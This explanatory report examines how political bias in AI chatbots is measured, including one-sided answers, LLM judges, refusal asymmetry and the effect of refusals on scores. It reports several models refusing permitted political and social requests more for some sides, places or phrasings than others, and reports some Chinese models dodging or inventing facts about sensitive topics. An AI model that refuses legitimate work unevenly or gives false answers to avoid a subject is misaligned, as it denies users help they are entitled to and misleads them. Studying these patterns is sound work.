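| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 points left | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 28 | 0 | 7 points left | 7% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* covers the other two. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab describes as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%, and these answers far outnumbered its right-leaning ones. Readers in 2025 rated DeepSeek's models as nearly neutral, but they were judging an overall impression, while the *Post* tested a different DeepSeek model and counted which arguments were present.

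Grok and Gemini have the same lean, but Grok presented only one side in 22 of its 30 answers, while Gemini presented both sides in 28. Grok's one-sided answers nearly cancelled out because some favored the left and others the right. On trans rights, it gave only the right-leaning case. A developer who looked only at lean would rate the two models as equally balanced, but someone who asks Grok a single question will probably get only one side. For Claude, lean and one-sidedness are both 43% because all its one-sided answers favored the same side.

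Thirty questions are enough to establish some of these differences but not others. If a left-only answer counts as −1, a two-sided answer as 0 and a right-only answer as +1, Grok's average is −0.067, with a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the questions are a random sample of the political questions the *Post* could have asked, the standard error is 0.85 divided by the square root of 30, or 0.16, and the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points. Grok's lean on the larger set of questions could therefore be anywhere from 37 points left to 24 points right. Gemini's margin is about 9 points and its range also includes zero, but that margin is only a rough guide because it rests on two one-sided answers.

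The difference in one-sidedness is much more certain, with 95% ranges of about 56% to 86% for Grok and 2% to 21% for Gemini. The margins for GPT-5.5 and Claude are about 18 points each, too small to account for their leftward leans. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that all the chatbots leaned left, including Grok, but Grok's split of 12 answers to 10 is too close to support that claim. The questions were not a random sample, so these margins leave out any error from the choice of questions.

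The word limit is a reason to doubt the test, because a short answer has less room for a second argument. Balance was still possible within the limit, since Gemini gave 28 two-sided answers. But in the replication, GPT-5.5 and Claude gave fewer left-only answers without the limit, so the percentages describe how the models behave when their answers must be short.

The "both sides" label can also include answers that favor one side, because the *Post*'s coding ignores which side an answer finally recommends. The replication partly checked for this by leaving out the *Post*'s instructions and using only the more evenly contested questions. Claude gave serious attention to right-leaning arguments in every answer but still showed some preference for the left in 29.5% of them.

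### Can a language model be the judge?

Journalists can read 180 short answers, but IssueBench produces more than three million texts for each model it tests. A project of that size needs an LLM judge to label the texts, so its results depend on how accurate those labels are.

Researchers usually check the judge by comparing its labels with people's. Two members of the IssueBench team labelled the same 500 texts and disagreed on only 14. The team then tested 13 language models as judges. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a macro F1 score of 0.77. Macro F1 measures how well a judge finds the texts that belong in each category without including texts that don't. It counts every category equally, and a perfect score is 1. Most of the errors were between "only" and "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88. The judge almost never mistook a positive text for a negative one. Its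 labels are therefore better evidence of which side a model takes than of how often it hedges.

In the bilingual study, agreement between human annotators was 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.81 and did about equally well in both languages. Lim and Röttger tested it on Chinese texts before relying on it, which matters when a study is about the language of the prompt.

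Judges do very well on short answers with simple labels. In the replication of the *Post* test, GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched 178 of the newspaper's 180. Longer answers were harder to label. A second judge, Claude Fable 5, matched about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial labels. Most disagreements were over answers without a word limit, where Claude sometimes chose "both" for a text that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Whether an answer counts as one-sided therefore depends partly on how much attention to the other side a judge requires.

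Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar difference between two judges that compared answers to paired prompts. When both answers were helpful but one had more depth or better evidence, Claude graded the pair as not even-handed. The other judge appeared to give such differences less weight. Two judges can therefore produce different scores even if neither favours a party.

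A judge may also have a political lean of its own. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A judge with this habit would exaggerate the leftward lean of any model that writes neutrally, whereas one might expect a left-leaning judge to see left-leaning text as normal and understate the slant of other models. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content, so they would be poor judges of extreme text on either side.

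The IssueBench judge has an easier task, because deciding whether an essay praises or criticises gender-inclusive language requires much less political judgment than placing a whole article on a left-right scale. The researchers bring in the parties only later, through the voters' answers. A judge's lean could still affect the results, for example if it tended to label mild praise for left-wing policies as neutral. Comparing its labels with those of human annotators would not reveal this lean if the annotators shared it. A stronger check would be to recruit annotators from both parties and see whether the judge makes more errors on texts from one side. Language models cannot yet replace readers in this role, since Hall told Harrison that AI can't currently predict accurately how users will perceive slant.

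### When an accurate answer counts as slant

If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, a model that reports that evidence accurately may look biased. The replication of the *Post* test gives the example of tariffs, which ample evidence suggests tend to do harm. Most Republicans used to cite that evidence, but scepticism about tariffs now counts as left-leaning. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

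Some questions also assigned the right a position that few conservatives hold. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. A model that says no agrees with most Republicans as well as most Democrats, but its answer could still count toward its left-only share. Another question asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail, wording that encourages readers of any party to choose the second option. The replication dealt with the unpopular positions by keeping only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

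The main reply is that evidence alone can't settle many of the questions, because they are about values. Hall points out that people can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. Giving only the case against executions is therefore a choice that the facts don't require. Democratic readers also saw a leftward slant in most companies' models, which suggests that the complaint doesn't come only from people who dislike the evidence.

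Comparing models also weakens the objection. GPT-5.5 and Gemini answered the same questions under the same word limit, and GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers while Gemini gave two. The evidence on those questions was the same for both models, so it cannot explain the difference. It could still explain part of a lean that many models share. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which training for truthfulness tended to produce a left-leaning bias. They also suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness. They say their results cannot settle the cause.

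Conversely, the lowest one-sidedness score is not always the best result. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, saying that expansion could strengthen the American economy. That answer counted as two-sided and helped make Gemini look balanced, although many readers would prefer a model that simply said no.

Testers can reduce the problem by deciding which questions have a well-supported answer before they see any model's responses, and then scoring those questions for accuracy. In a short test, these decisions can change the result a lot. If the *Post* had treated five of GPT-5.5's 24 left-only answers as accurate rather than slanted, the model's left-only share would have fallen from 80% to 63%.

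## How are unequal refusals measured, and what do they do to the other scores?

The invented model refused to write one of its two jokes, but a single pair is weak evidence. Refusal tests therefore use a set of many matched requests. The refusal asymmetry is the difference in refusal rate between the two halves of the set.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of requests. One request in each pair asks for help with a left-wing cause, such as a leaflet for stricter gun laws, and the other asks for the same help with its right-wing counterpart. The model responds as follows.

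| | Answers the right-wing request | Refuses the right-wing request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the left-wing request | 174 pairs | 12 pairs |
| Refuses the left-wing request | 4 pairs | 10 pairs |

The model refuses 22 of the 200 right-wing requests (11%) and 14 of the 200 left-wing ones (7%), so the refusal asymmetry is 4 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 16 discordant pairs, in which the model refuses one request and answers the other. It refuses only the right-wing request in 12 of these pairs and only the left-wing request in 4, which gives (12 − 4) / 200 = 4%. The 10 pairs in which it refuses both requests and the 174 in which it refuses neither don't affect the gap.

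McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the model had no tendency to refuse one side more than the other, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time (p = 0.077). This result hints at unequal treatment but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and p would fall to 0.007.

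A test that ignores the pairing discards information. Comparing 22 refusals out of 200 with 14 out of 200, as if the two sets of requests were independent, gives a p of about 0.16. If the model had refused both halves of 60 pairs instead of ten, that p would rise to about 0.40, even though the discordant pairs, where it refused only one half, would be the same.

If a model rarely refuses, a test needs many prompt pairs to detect unequal refusals. Even if the model refuses only prompts from one side, it takes six discordant pairs, in which it refuses one prompt and answers the other, to bring p below 0.05. If 1% of pairs are discordant, the test needs about 600 pairs to produce six.

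The asymmetry can also be zero when a model often treats the two sides unequally. If it refuses only the left-wing request in 50 pairs and only the right-wing request in another 50, the two groups cancel out, much as Grok's one-sided answers did in the *Washington Post* test. The share of discordant pairs, 8% in the example, is therefore worth reporting too. That share can be high without any political bias, because a model that refuses borderline requests at random will also produce many discordant pairs. Sending the identical request twice shows how many to expect by chance.

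### What counts as a refusal

Models can withhold help without saying no. A model asked for a leaflet against stricter gun laws might decline outright, which is a full refusal. It might instead write the leaflet but put a warning about gun deaths at the top. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) calls this a partial refusal, meaning that the model does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer, an ethical comment or some other element of refusal. The model might also reject the premise of the request by replying that nobody is proposing stricter laws. Or it might give a thin answer, writing three sentences for a hunter who opposes stricter laws and a full page for a campaigner who supports them.

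All four responses leave the hunter worse off than the campaigner, but a count of full refusals includes only the outright refusal. A broader count is harder to make accurately. Khorramrouz and Levy had language models sort responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliance, then compared the labels with those of two human annotators. The F1 score was 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. The models often labelled a response as a partial refusal when the annotators did not. A gap between two groups in full refusals is therefore much better evidence than a gap in partial ones.

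### Refusals about social groups

Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 requests for demeaning text, such as an essay on why members of some group should not hold important jobs, and inserted each of 41 groups in turn. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. A model should usually refuse such requests, so the concern is that it refuses them more reliably for some groups than for others.

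All the models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims, and least often when they were Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. Heterosexuals received less protection than any other sexual orientation. Transgender men and women generally received more protection than other men and women, but GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender (p = 0.087).

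Khorramrouz and Levy compared the groups' overall rates with a chi-square test, which doesn't account for every group appearing in the same 800 requests. As in the leaflet example, this usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the differences they found are probably sound. A paired test might also have found one for GPT-4o. They ran each request only once, so some of the smaller differences might not appear if the requests were run again.

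### Refusals about countries in conflict

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) gave each of seven open-weight models 800 pairs of scenarios in which two countries trade places. In one version of a pair set in 2028, the Russian armed forces bomb an apartment building to kill a single militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the other version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the dead are Russian. The model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue the case for the attacker or the target. In 600 of the pairs, the countries were in conflict or political tension. The other 200 were controls with fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, or countries on good terms, such as France and Germany.

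On the pairs about rival countries, two models had almost identical overall refusal rates. The American GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of requests and the Chinese Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22.2%. But GPT-OSS refused exactly one request in only 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for Qwen. GPT-OSS therefore refused both requests in about 19% of pairs, and Qwen refused both in about 13%. When GPT-OSS refused a scenario, it mostly did so whichever country was the attacker. In more than half of the pairs where Qwen refused anything, whether the user got an answer depended on the names of the countries. The share of pairs with exactly one refusal does not show which country benefited.

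Qwen3.5-122B also rejected the premise of only one version in 22.3% of pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. The other five models did so in at most 2.8%. Abboud and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models have learned facts about the world. For example, a model may accept the version of a scenario that matches which country actually invaded the other, and correct the other version as false.

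The results of two changes to the prompts support this explanation. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to assume the stated facts were accurate, one-sided rejections became rarer and both Qwen models treated the countries more evenly. When they moved the scenarios from 2028 to 2023, a year the training data covers, Qwen3.5-122B's one-sided rejections rose to 27.8%. Plausibility does not explain every one-sided rejection, since 56 of the 260 across all the models disputed whether one of the parties was a country, rather than what had happened.

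### Refusals that follow a government's concerns

The largest differences appear in requests about China. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese-developed models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in caution or competence is unlikely to explain it.

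Users also missed information when Chinese models answered, because some disputed the question, left out the main facts or made up an answer. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu did not use matched requests, so their results do not show which feature of a question led to a refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 216 matched requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. Each topic appeared in every combination of three settings (China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place), two directions (for and against the government) and two kinds of activity (expressing an opinion and organising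 other people). Only the city names and the word for the government changed between settings.

In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the fictional place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and instead pointed the user to official channels.

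The kind of activity also affected refusals more than its political direction. Asking for help with organising people, rather than with expressing an opinion, raised the refusal rate by 27.1 points, while opposing the government raised it by 15.0. The models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests that only criticised it. A test that compared only pro-government and anti-government requests would have found a difference but missed the larger effect of the kind of activity. Research on Chinese social media describes a similar pattern, in which censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action.

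These results do not establish that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. The four American models in the experiment also refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Liu and colleagues note that their design shows what the models respond to but not how they came to respond that way.

The matched requests were also far more informative than an overall comparison of the two countries' models. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But assigning the eight models to the two countries at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and leaving out two permissive American models reduced the difference to −0.9 points.

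Counting only explicit refusals would understate the restrictions in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of a Chinese setting on refusals was about 42 points smaller than in English. But 23% of the Chinese answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% of the English ones.

### Partisanship or a filter?

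None of these experiments replaces one party with another, so they cannot show whether a model refuses Republicans more often than Democrats. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude comes closer, since it counts refusals on paired requests from opposing political sides. But even a clear difference between parties could have more than one explanation. The model might favour one party, or it might have learned to react to words that are common in abusive messages and appear more often in requests about one side. A separate filter might also react to those words.

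Adding requests for praise helps distinguish these explanations. A model that favours Democrats should tend to refuse both to mock Democrats and to praise Republicans. A filter that reacts to the word "Democrats" would block praise of them as often as mockery. If the model refuses only to mock Democrats and will praise either party, it probably has a rule against abuse that covers one group better than the other. The results of Khorramrouz and Levy look most like this last case. The American left often defends many of the well-protected groups, but atheists, who mostly vote Democratic, and Christians were among the three least protected religious groups in every model. How often a group is abused seems to explain that pattern better than party does.

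Another control is to keep the meaning and change the words, which Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) did by translation in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Of those it refused, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and the refusal rate for sentences about a "Black person" was 17.8%. Gemini refused none in either language.

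All 169 discordant pairs fall on one side, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If GPT-5.2 consistently objected to generalising about Black people, it should have refused at least some of the Swahili sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusals probably depend on English wording, although they could not observe the mechanism. Some of the translations were poor, so the model may not always have recognised the group. They also call the refusals false because the sentences were neutral. That is debatable, because "A Black person tends to..." invites a stereotype, and a judge model found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions. Stereotypes were about as common in the Swahili completions, which makes the lack of refusals there look worse.

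Testers can also keep the sensitive subject and make the task harmless. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to label each request by how much it would help people organise, instead of carrying it out. Three of the four labelled every request, and they correctly labelled criticism of the government as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. So they could tell criticism from organising, although the Chinese-developed models as a group had refused many requests for both. The fourth, Doubao, refused to label about 85% of the requests that involved organising political activity in China. Labelling a request does not help anyone organise, so this looks like a filter reacting to the subject. Pan and Xu also report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

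Finally, a tester needs to know how much of an effect comes from the form of a request. Models may be slightly more likely to refuse when asked to help organise anything, so Liu and colleagues included apolitical activities as a placebo. Asking for help with organising raised refusals by only 8 points for apolitical activities, compared with 27.1 for political ones. They also used fictional places to check whether naming any city would trigger a refusal. It did not, as the Chinese models responded to requests about these places much as they did to requests about the foreign democracy.

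A filter with no political purpose can still have political effects. If it reacts to "illegal aliens" but not to "undocumented immigrants", people who use the first phrase, mostly on the right, will get less help. The effect on them is the same whether or not anyone intended it. The cause matters to developers, because fixing a word filter is different from fixing a preference for one party, and to researchers who want to claim that the model has a political disposition.

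### Refusals as missing answers

Refusals also leave gaps in the other measures. If a model refuses, researchers cannot record which side it would have taken on a questionnaire or rate the essay it would have written. How they handle these gaps can determine the result.

*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT was asked for its opinion on the 62 statements of the Political Compass. With GPT-4, the chatbot declined to give an opinion on 52 of them, answered five directly, and answered the other five after a disclaimer that it has no personal opinions. The test counted a neutral summary of different viewpoints as a refusal. That makes sense when the question is whether the chatbot gives opinions, but the same summary would be a good answer in a test of balanced writing.

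The 2023 test measured how often the chatbot gave an opinion, not which way its opinions leaned. Suppose eight of GPT-4's ten opinions leaned left and two leaned right. The table shows three ways to handle the other 52 statements. The average counts a left-leaning answer as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a right-leaning one as +1.

| Treatment of the refusals | Left-leaning share | Average |
|---|---|---|
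| Drop them | 80% | −0.60 |
| Score them as neutral | 13% | −0.10 |
| Report bounds | 13% to 97% | −0.94 to +0.74 |

Dropping the refusals gives a score that accurately describes the ten answers GPT-4 gave. That score describes all 62 statements only if GPT-4 would have leaned the same way on the ones it declined, and there is little reason to assume that. A developer may have trained the model to avoid the topics on which its answers would have been most partisan, or the ones on which they would have annoyed both sides equally. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* warns that studies which discard unclear answers may be throwing out most of a chatbot's refusals. Faulborn and colleagues took a similar risk when they discarded the answers their classifier was unsure about.

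Scoring refusals as neutral is reasonable when a test measures how often users get a political opinion, because a chatbot that declines hasn't pushed the user towards either side. But the method makes any model look moderate if it refuses often enough. A model that declined 95% of questions and gave strongly partisan answers to the rest would score close to the centre, as would a model that gave balanced answers to every question.

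Researchers can calculate bounds instead of guessing the missing answers. The lower bound assumes that none of them would have been left-leaning (8 / 62 = 13%), and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have been (60 / 62 = 97%). The gap between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, here 84%, so it shows how little can be learned from ten answers. Researchers can narrow the gap by pressing the model to answer. When the prompt demanded a multiple-choice answer, GPT-4 responded directly about 80% of the time, which would leave a gap of about 20 points. However, a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have volunteered.

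Bounds can also show that a finding holds despite refusals. In Convovo's voting test, GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats 97% of the time, but that figure leaves out the 313 of 1,437 times it declined to choose. If it had chosen a Republican every one of those times, Democrats would still have received about 76% of its recommendations. Refusals therefore cannot account for the model's preference under that prompt, though they may still matter in ordinary use.

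Dropping refusals distorts the results most when the refusals are themselves the unequal treatment. If a model writes 100 excellent essays for left-wing causes and 60 equally good ones for right-wing causes, but refuses the other 40, a tester who scores only the completed pairs will find perfect balance. Scoring the missing essays as neutral doesn't help much, because a user who is refused gets no essay, not a neutral one.

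Abboud and colleagues report their results with and without refusals, which shows how much this choice can matter. Their main score runs from 0 to 15 and rises as a model's two responses to a pair become more unequal. On rival countries, Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96, the worst of the seven models. Without the pairs that contained a full or partial refusal, its score fell to 3.56, better than four of the other models' scores after the same exclusion. That comparison is loose because each model was left with a different set of pairs. Excluding refusals slightly raised GPT-OSS-120B's score, from 2.87 to 2.98. That model had often refused both halves of a pair, and two identical refusals count as equal treatment even though neither user gets any help.

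Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, propose to measure avoidance and lean separately. They borrow a method from psychological testing called item response theory, which gives every statement its own weight instead of counting them all equally. The first stage estimates how likely a model is to avoid each statement:

P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements. A model whose θ equals b is as likely to avoid the statement as to answer it, and a describes how sharply the statement separates models with high θ from models with low θ. The second stage estimates the model's lean from the statements it answered.

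In a pilot with 105 statements about American politics, ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.2-1B did so 55.02% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested. This fairly describes how often the models take sides, but the second stage depends on the few answers ChatGPT gave, and separating the two scores does not show what it would have answered otherwise. The avoidance rate also depends heavily on the test. In the 2023 test with the Political Compass, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 declined to give an opinion on only 33 of the 62 statements, or 53%.

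## Do the measures agree when the same models take several of them?

Testing whether two measures agree requires applying both to the same models. If one model answers a questionnaire and another writes essays, their scores may differ because the models differ. Only a handful of studies have applied more than one measure to the same models, and most of them compare stated opinions with another measure.

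Convergent validity is how closely tests meant to measure the same thing agree. Two tests agree on direction if both place the typical model on the left, and on order if the model furthest left on one is also furthest left on the other. Suppose three models score −1, −2 and −3 on a questionnaire and −3, −2 and −1 for their essays, where negative numbers mean left. Both tests put every model on the left, with identical averages, but the rankings are reversed. Agreement on direction is enough to support a claim that chatbots generally lean left. A developer who picks the model with the most centrist questionnaire score, hoping for balanced essays, relies on agreement on order.

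### Four methods and one direction

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) scored 20 chat models in four ways. He also tested six base models and two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had extra training on partisan text.

One of Rozado's methods compares a model's vocabulary with that of American politicians. He picked out 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress used unusually often in their remarks between 2010 and 2022, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favoured, such as "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". He then had each model write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and calculated whether its use of the phrases was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'. For two further methods, an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the same recommendations as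 left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the same comments as negative, neutral or positive towards their subject. For the fourth method, each model took the Political Compass and two similar quizzes ten times each.

All four methods put the chat models on the left. Every chat model's phrases were closer to the Democrats', and the judge found mostly left-leaning views in every chat model's recommendations. The models generally wrote more warmly about left-of-centre figures and, on average, scored left of centre on the quizzes. Every method placed LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT on the intended side, so each can detect at least a large political difference.

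The agreement is weaker evidence because the methods are not independent. Three of them score the same pool of texts, and the same judge produced two of the scores. The phrase count may also make even neutral text look somewhat Democratic. RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, and Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". He tried the phrase count on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' bias. This is good evidence that the count puts texts in roughly the right order, but it doesn't rule out a leftward error of the same size for every outlet, because that would leave the correlation unchanged.

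The base models are an exception to the agreement on direction. They leaned slightly left in the three text measures but scored close to the centre on the quizzes. Rozado suspects this is again because base models often answer quiz questions incoherently.

To combine the methods, Rozado converted each result into a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a model's score on one method, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on that method. If the judge's labels averaged −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a model with −0.7 would get a z-score of −2. This conversion puts the four methods on the same scale, and Rozado then averaged each model's four z-scores. A z-score of zero means that a model is average among those tested, not that it is politically neutral.

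Google's Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least biased chat model, followed by an early version of Grok. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most biased, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the second most. The larger Gemma 1.1 7b ranked only 16th of 20, so the 2b model may have ranked first only because very small models' answers depend little on the questions.

Rozado reports this final order but no correlations between the four rankings behind it, and averaging hides how well they match. A model that is among the least biased on two methods and among the most biased on the other two ends up in the middle, as does a model that is average on all four. The spread of the combined scores would help show how well the methods agree, because the averaged z-scores would have a standard deviation of 1 if the methods correlated perfectly and 0.5 if they were unrelated. Rozado has published the models' responses, so other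 researchers could do the calculation. *Style over Story* (2025), a paper about the kinds of stories that models prefer, cites his work as evidence that political tests and text analyses converge. His results support convergence on the direction of bias, but he cautions that a different mixture of methods might have ranked the models differently.

### Questionnaires and the labelling of news

Sakhawat and colleagues tested more directly whether the measures rank models in the same order. Each of their 26 models took the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8 Values questionnaires ten times. Each model also rated about 1,000 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that averages the ratings of several media monitors. On average, the models' ratings were 0.26 points further left than the labels.

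The models' questionnaire scores did not help predict their labelling errors, although they should have if a model's own position affected how it reads the news. Economic position and errors on economic news had a correlation of 0.065, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across all the articles, the correlation between the Compass economic score and the average labelling error is about 0.02, calculated from the per-model results that Sakhawat and colleagues published. For instance, Grok 4 was the closest of the 26 models to the centre on the Compass's economic axis, at −0.4, but rated articles 0.38 points too far left. GPT-5 mini was much further from the centre, at −5.9, but its ratings were off by only 0.15.

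Random variation between runs does not explain this well. About 90% of the variation in the Compass economic scores came from differences between models rather than between repeated runs of the same model, and each model's labelling error is averaged over about 1,000 articles.

The implications for political slant are less clear, because labelling an article is a different task from writing one. A model could have strong opinions and write slanted essays but still judge other people's articles accurately. The labels are also rough, because Ground News gives every article from an outlet the same one. A model that correctly labels a partisan newspaper's weather report as neutral is therefore marked wrong. The low correlation is a reason not to use questionnaires to choose an LLM judge, but it does not show that questionnaires fail to predict a model's own writing.

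The questionnaires did not match each other closely either. The economic scales of the Compass and SapplyValues correlated at 0.55, and Grok 4 scored slightly left of centre on the first and right of centre on the second. The Compass's social axis is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but it had almost no correlation (0.05) with the SapplyValues scale for authority. It correlated at −0.64 with the scale for cultural progressivism, so models with more libertarian Compass scores tended to be more progressive. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the Compass mixes up social conservatism with support for authority when models take it. Two tests can therefore disagree because they use the same name for different properties. If two questionnaires on the same subject correlate at only 0.55, either one is unlikely to correlate much better with an essay test.

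### Answers that differ more than arguments

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) compared the side that models take with the reasons they give. Six open models responded to the 62 Compass statements under 420 prompts, producing 156,240 responses. Some prompts required one of the four Compass answers and an explanation, while others left the form of the response open. Most also told the model to respond as a particular kind of person, such as a 65-year-old or someone on the far right.

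These personas greatly changed the forced-choice answers. Mixtral, for example, moved to the far left or the far right of the Compass depending on the politics it had to adopt. The researchers then grouped similar sentences from about 70,000 open responses and found 584 recurring arguments, which they call tropes. On questions about social values, 32 arguments appeared under every political persona, including the claim that marijuana does less harm than other legal substances.

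Wright and colleagues grouped sentences from responses that supported a statement separately from sentences in responses that opposed it, so an argument shared by the far-left and far-right personas comes from open responses that took the same side on the same statement. The personas appear to have had less effect on what the models wrote than on which option they picked. This evidence covers only the most repetitive part of the writing, because the grouping procedure discarded 95% of the sentences.

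A direct comparison of the two formats supports the same conclusion. For each statement, Wright and colleagues calculated the shares of agreement, disagreement and neither under each format, then measured the distance between the formats as half the sum of the differences. Suppose a model agrees 80% of the time and disagrees 20% of the time in forced choice, but in open text agrees 30%, disagrees 50% and takes no side in 20%. The differences are 50, 30 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was smallest for left-leaning personas in all six models. When Llama 3 played someone on the far right, its open and forced-choice responses differed 90% of the time. Wright and colleagues see this as evidence that the models lean left by default, since playing a left-wing persona would change little of what they write. Some of the distance must come from errors by the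 classifier that sorted the open responses, which was right 87% of the time.

*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared survey answers, free text and images. Some of the image requests were refused, which leaves the same kind of gap as an unanswered question.

### Three scores from one set of paired prompts

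Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation produced three scores from the same responses, so differences in subject matter cannot explain why the scores disagree. It covered six models and 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in American politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the model helped both sides with similar depth and quality. Opposing perspectives is the share of responses that acknowledged the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument. Refusals is the share of requests the model declined. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged the other side less often than Llama 4 and also refused less often, so the table gives upper limits for them on both measures.

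| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The models rank differently in the three columns. Gemini has the highest score for even-handedness but is one of the bottom two for opposing perspectives. Claude Opus leads on opposing perspectives, although it refuses more often than Claude Sonnet and Grok. The rank correlation between even-handedness and opposing perspectives ranges from −0.09 to 0.14, depending on whether Gemini or GPT-5 comes last on opposing perspectives. The ranking by refusals is closer to the ranking by even-handedness. Among the four models with exact figures for both, Grok does best and Llama worst on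 both measures, and only the two Claude models change places.

Gemini's scores make sense because Anthropic's even-handedness score depends on how two responses compare, while its opposing perspectives score depends on each response separately. A model that argues only for the side it is asked to support could score 100% on even-handedness and 0% on opposing perspectives. Many of the prompts ask for one-sided text, such as a persuasive essay, so a model can score low on opposing perspectives because it followed the request.

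The refusal score is an overall rate, so it does not measure refusal asymmetry. Llama 4 could have scored 9% with no asymmetry, or with an asymmetry of 18 points if it refused only one side's requests.

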